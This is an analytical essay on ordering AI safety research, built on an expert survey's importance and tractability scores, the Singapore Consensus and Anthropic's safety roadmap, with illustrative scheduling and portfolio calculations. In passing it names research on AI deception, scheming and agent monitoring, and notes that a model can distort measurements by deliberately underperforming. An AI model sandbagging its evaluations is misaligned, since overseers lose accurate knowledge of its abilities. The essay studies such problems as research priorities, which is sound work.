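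The experts gave each area two scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they judged whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table gives the six highest scores, the three lowest, and one from the middle.

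| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
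| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling access to a model's weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks can still generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training finds its way to a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The experts rated practical tests and monitoring highly and put the theory of deep learning last. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The experts rated only two areas as more important than controlling access to weights, but they doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting several years for this and similar security work.

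O'Brien and colleagues also warn that the results show only a general direction, because so few people answered. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to sixth place. The experts may also have favoured their own fields, and the researchers could not check this because the survey was anonymous.

Another 29 areas have no score because two or fewer experts rated their importance or tractability. They include every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a subject METR investigated at Anthropic the following year. A funder who read only the ranking could mistake the missing scores for low ones.

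The definition of importance also prevents the ranking from separating work against unrecoverable losses from work against large losses that people could repair. An expert who thought that one area would prevent a $20 billion computer failure and another would prevent human extinction could reasonably give both a 5. Even the lowest score was positive, so experts could not use a score to show that research in an area would do more harm than good. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities would help developers produce them.

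### What other documents rank

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from universities, industry and government. Casper and Mindermann updated it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) after a second meeting, with contributors from 13 countries. They describe it as an agenda to accompany Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report.

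The new edition lists urgent research in seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and loss of control. It doesn't rank the areas, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the contributors disagreed about how to prioritise the research. But they do indicate how soon some of it is needed. For example, better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, and a major biological attack that relies on AI may be possible "within months or years".

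The published priorities also provide some of the information needed to work out an order. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the ability. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards, so the filters have to be ready before training starts. Defences that protect the public, such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, have to be ready before open models catch up. That could be as little as three months after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and both of these defences may take longer than that to set up.

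Casper and Mindermann give another reason to do some work early. Society gets few chances to practise recovering from AI disruptions, so they want people to learn from today's cyber threats before worse ones arrive. In some areas, though, more research may not be the best next step. For example, they consider the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse fairly mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

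The 2025 edition of the Consensus had three parts: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems in use. After a year of growing misuse, the contributors added a fourth, on making society better able to withstand failures. This was a sensible response to evidence, but it had to wait for the next meeting. Priorities could change faster if an agenda stated in advance what evidence would justify moving money from one area to another.

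Two other rankings show that priorities depend on what people are asked to rank. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks security work separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, testing protocols and ways of responding to incidents, which the field mostly lacks. Many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out and need governments or several organisations to act together. Multiplying the two rankings together would hide this difference, which matters a good deal to a small funder. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks 24 risks instead of research areas. Experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for each, even with practical, cost-effective precautions. But the largest risk isn't necessarily the best research topic, because researchers may not know how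 to reduce it.

A company's plan can be more specific, because the company controls its own staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on the roadmap. For one goal, Anthropic reports high confidence in achieving most of the work but only moderate confidence in the parts that rely on interpretability. It warns that applying interpretability methods to a new model may take longer than the time available before release. This warning about lead time suggests that Anthropic should develop faster methods before the next model is ready, or allow more time before release.

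The roadmap's goals are "public goals" and not binding commitments, as Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He guesses that Anthropic keeps them out of the main policy because they change often. Frequent revision is reasonable in such a fast-moving field, but unless a company states beforehand what would make it revise a goal, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has responded to new evidence or missed a target.

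### From a list to an order

Importance multiplied by tractability gives a rough idea of how much good a project would do. To decide when to do it, a team also needs to know how long the work will take, what else the result would make possible, whether someone else will do it anyway, and when it will be too late to help.

This example uses four areas from the survey and one team that can work on only one area at a time. The promise scores in the table come from O'Brien and colleagues, and every other number is illustrative. Using the score as the value of a finished project is also an assumption.

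| Area | Promise score | Chance that others do it in time | Value left | Months of work | Useful until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting abilities | 21.25 | 50% | 10.6 | 6 | Month 30 |
| Monitoring agents | 19.70 | 60% | 7.9 | 6 | Month 24 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 18.59 | 20% | 14.9 | 6 | Month 30 |
| Controlling access to weights | 13.06 | 50% | 6.5 | 12 | Month 18 |

The first step is to multiply each score by the chance that nobody else will do the work, which gives the "value left". This is the same kind of discount as the one for work that later AI systems may take over. Companies that sell AI agents have their own reasons to monitor them, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may have an incentive to understate what their models can do, so fewer of them may look for hidden abilities. Finding hidden abilities now comes first, followed by forecasting, monitoring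 and access control.

The second step is to ask what each result makes possible. Forecasts and monitoring tools both depend on measurements, which a model can distort by deliberately underperforming. Suppose forecasting and monitoring are each worth 50 per cent more if the team has already learned to find hidden abilities. This is another reason to do that work first, so the order stays the same. The team would finish the first three projects by month 18, for a total value of 42.6. Access control would not be ready until month 30, a year too late to be worth anything. In the survey's order, the total would be 33.4, because the team would finish forecasting and monitoring before it could find hidden abilities.

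The last step is to add the dates. Access control has to be in place before the developer trains a model worth stealing, because nobody can recover copied weights. In this example the developer trains that model at month 18, so the team has to start work on access control by month 6. If the team does access control first, then hidden abilities, monitoring and forecasting, it finishes them at months 12, 18, 24 and 30. All four results are in time, and the total rises to 49.2. The team could also do hidden abilities first and access control second, but then any delay would make access control late.

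The final order is exactly the reverse of the survey's. That is an accident of the numbers, and changing one of them can change the order again:

- If the developer will not train a model worth stealing until month 30, access control can go last.
- If finding hidden abilities does nothing for the other projects, monitoring should come before it, because monitoring has the earlier date.
- If access control takes 18 months, the team cannot finish everything in time. Starting with access control would then bring a total of 37.3, while leaving it out would bring 42.6.

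In the 18-month case, access control should go first or not at all. It is worth doing only if its value is above 11.8, and its value in the table is 6.5. Its value would exceed 11.8 if the team were sure that nobody else would do the work, or if theft of the weights could lead to an unrecoverable loss that the survey's importance score doesn't capture and that doubled the value of the work. Even 18 months may be optimistic, since O'Brien and colleagues expect this kind of security research to take several years. It would probably be better to give the work to a separate, larger team that can start now.

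The chance that others will do the work didn't affect the final order when the team could finish everything in time, but it became decisive once the team had to drop something. A funder who has enough time but little idea of what others are doing should therefore worry most about dates and dependencies. A funder who is short of time should first find out what other funders plan to do.

### The case against a central order

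All of this assumes that someone can make reasonable estimates and that researchers will follow the resulting order. There are good reasons to doubt both.

Average ratings don't show how much experts disagree. In the survey, ratings for finding hidden abilities had an average variance of 0.29, so most experts gave similar answers. For AI designs whose safety people could verify mathematically, the variance was 2.80. It would be about 4 if half the experts had given a 1 and the other half a 5. Some experts evidently thought highly of this area and others thought it nearly useless, so its rank of 45th reflects hardly anyone's opinion. Weitzman's rule for searching among alternatives favours projects with a small chance of a large reward, which a ranking by averages tends to place low.

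Promising work is also hard to foresee. The respondents suggested 16 research directions that the list of 105 had left out. By the time O'Brien and colleagues published, new problems had appeared with reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. Their method also makes new ideas hard to include, because they chose most of the experts from people who had already published papers, and an idea that nobody has published on has no such expert to rate it.

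Researchers are also not interchangeable. Suppose a specialist in computer security would be only a fifth as productive as an expert if she switched to forecasting AI abilities. If the survey's scores measure value, her work would be worth about 4 in forecasting and 13 in access control, so she should stay in access control even though forecasting ranks higher. People tend to work harder on ideas they believe in. A central plan that sent everyone to the top of the list would lose much of this expertise and motivation.

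A diverse portfolio also protects against mistakes in the ranking. Suppose ten teams can each try one of two methods for making AI safe, and only one of the methods can work. The first has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, and the second has a 40 per cent chance. Each team that tries the right method has a 20 per cent chance of success. If all ten teams try the first method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 54 per cent. If six try the first and four try the second, the chance is 68 per cent.

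These are strong objections to a single fixed list, but an ordering rule is still needed because someone has to decide where the next grant or researcher goes. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without guidance, funders may follow the most visible laboratories and the current fashion. Doing so would also be an ordering rule, and probably a poor one.

A better rule is to send each new team wherever it adds most to the chance of success, given what the others are already doing. This rule produces the diverse portfolio by itself. In the example, the first team adds 12 percentage points if it tries the first method and 8 if it tries the second, so it should try the first. The second team should also try the first method, where it would still add 9.6 points. A third team would add only 7.7 points there, so it should try the second method. Assigning all ten teams this way gives the same division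 of six and four.

The rule needs only an estimate of what the next team would add, which each funder can make for itself. Funders will make different mistakes, which is an advantage. They would do better still if each published the dates it is working to, the results it is waiting for, and what would change its mind, since the others could then see which gaps to fill. A continuously updated survey, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, would help, especially if it also asked experts when each result is needed. Each funder could also keep some money for ideas on nobody's list.

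Letting everyone judge independently is much more dangerous when the research itself could cause an unrecoverable loss. Suppose ten teams each consider an experiment that nobody should run, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their judgements are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one team runs it. Researchers can choose most of their work for themselves, but for experiments like this they need a common rule about which checks come first.
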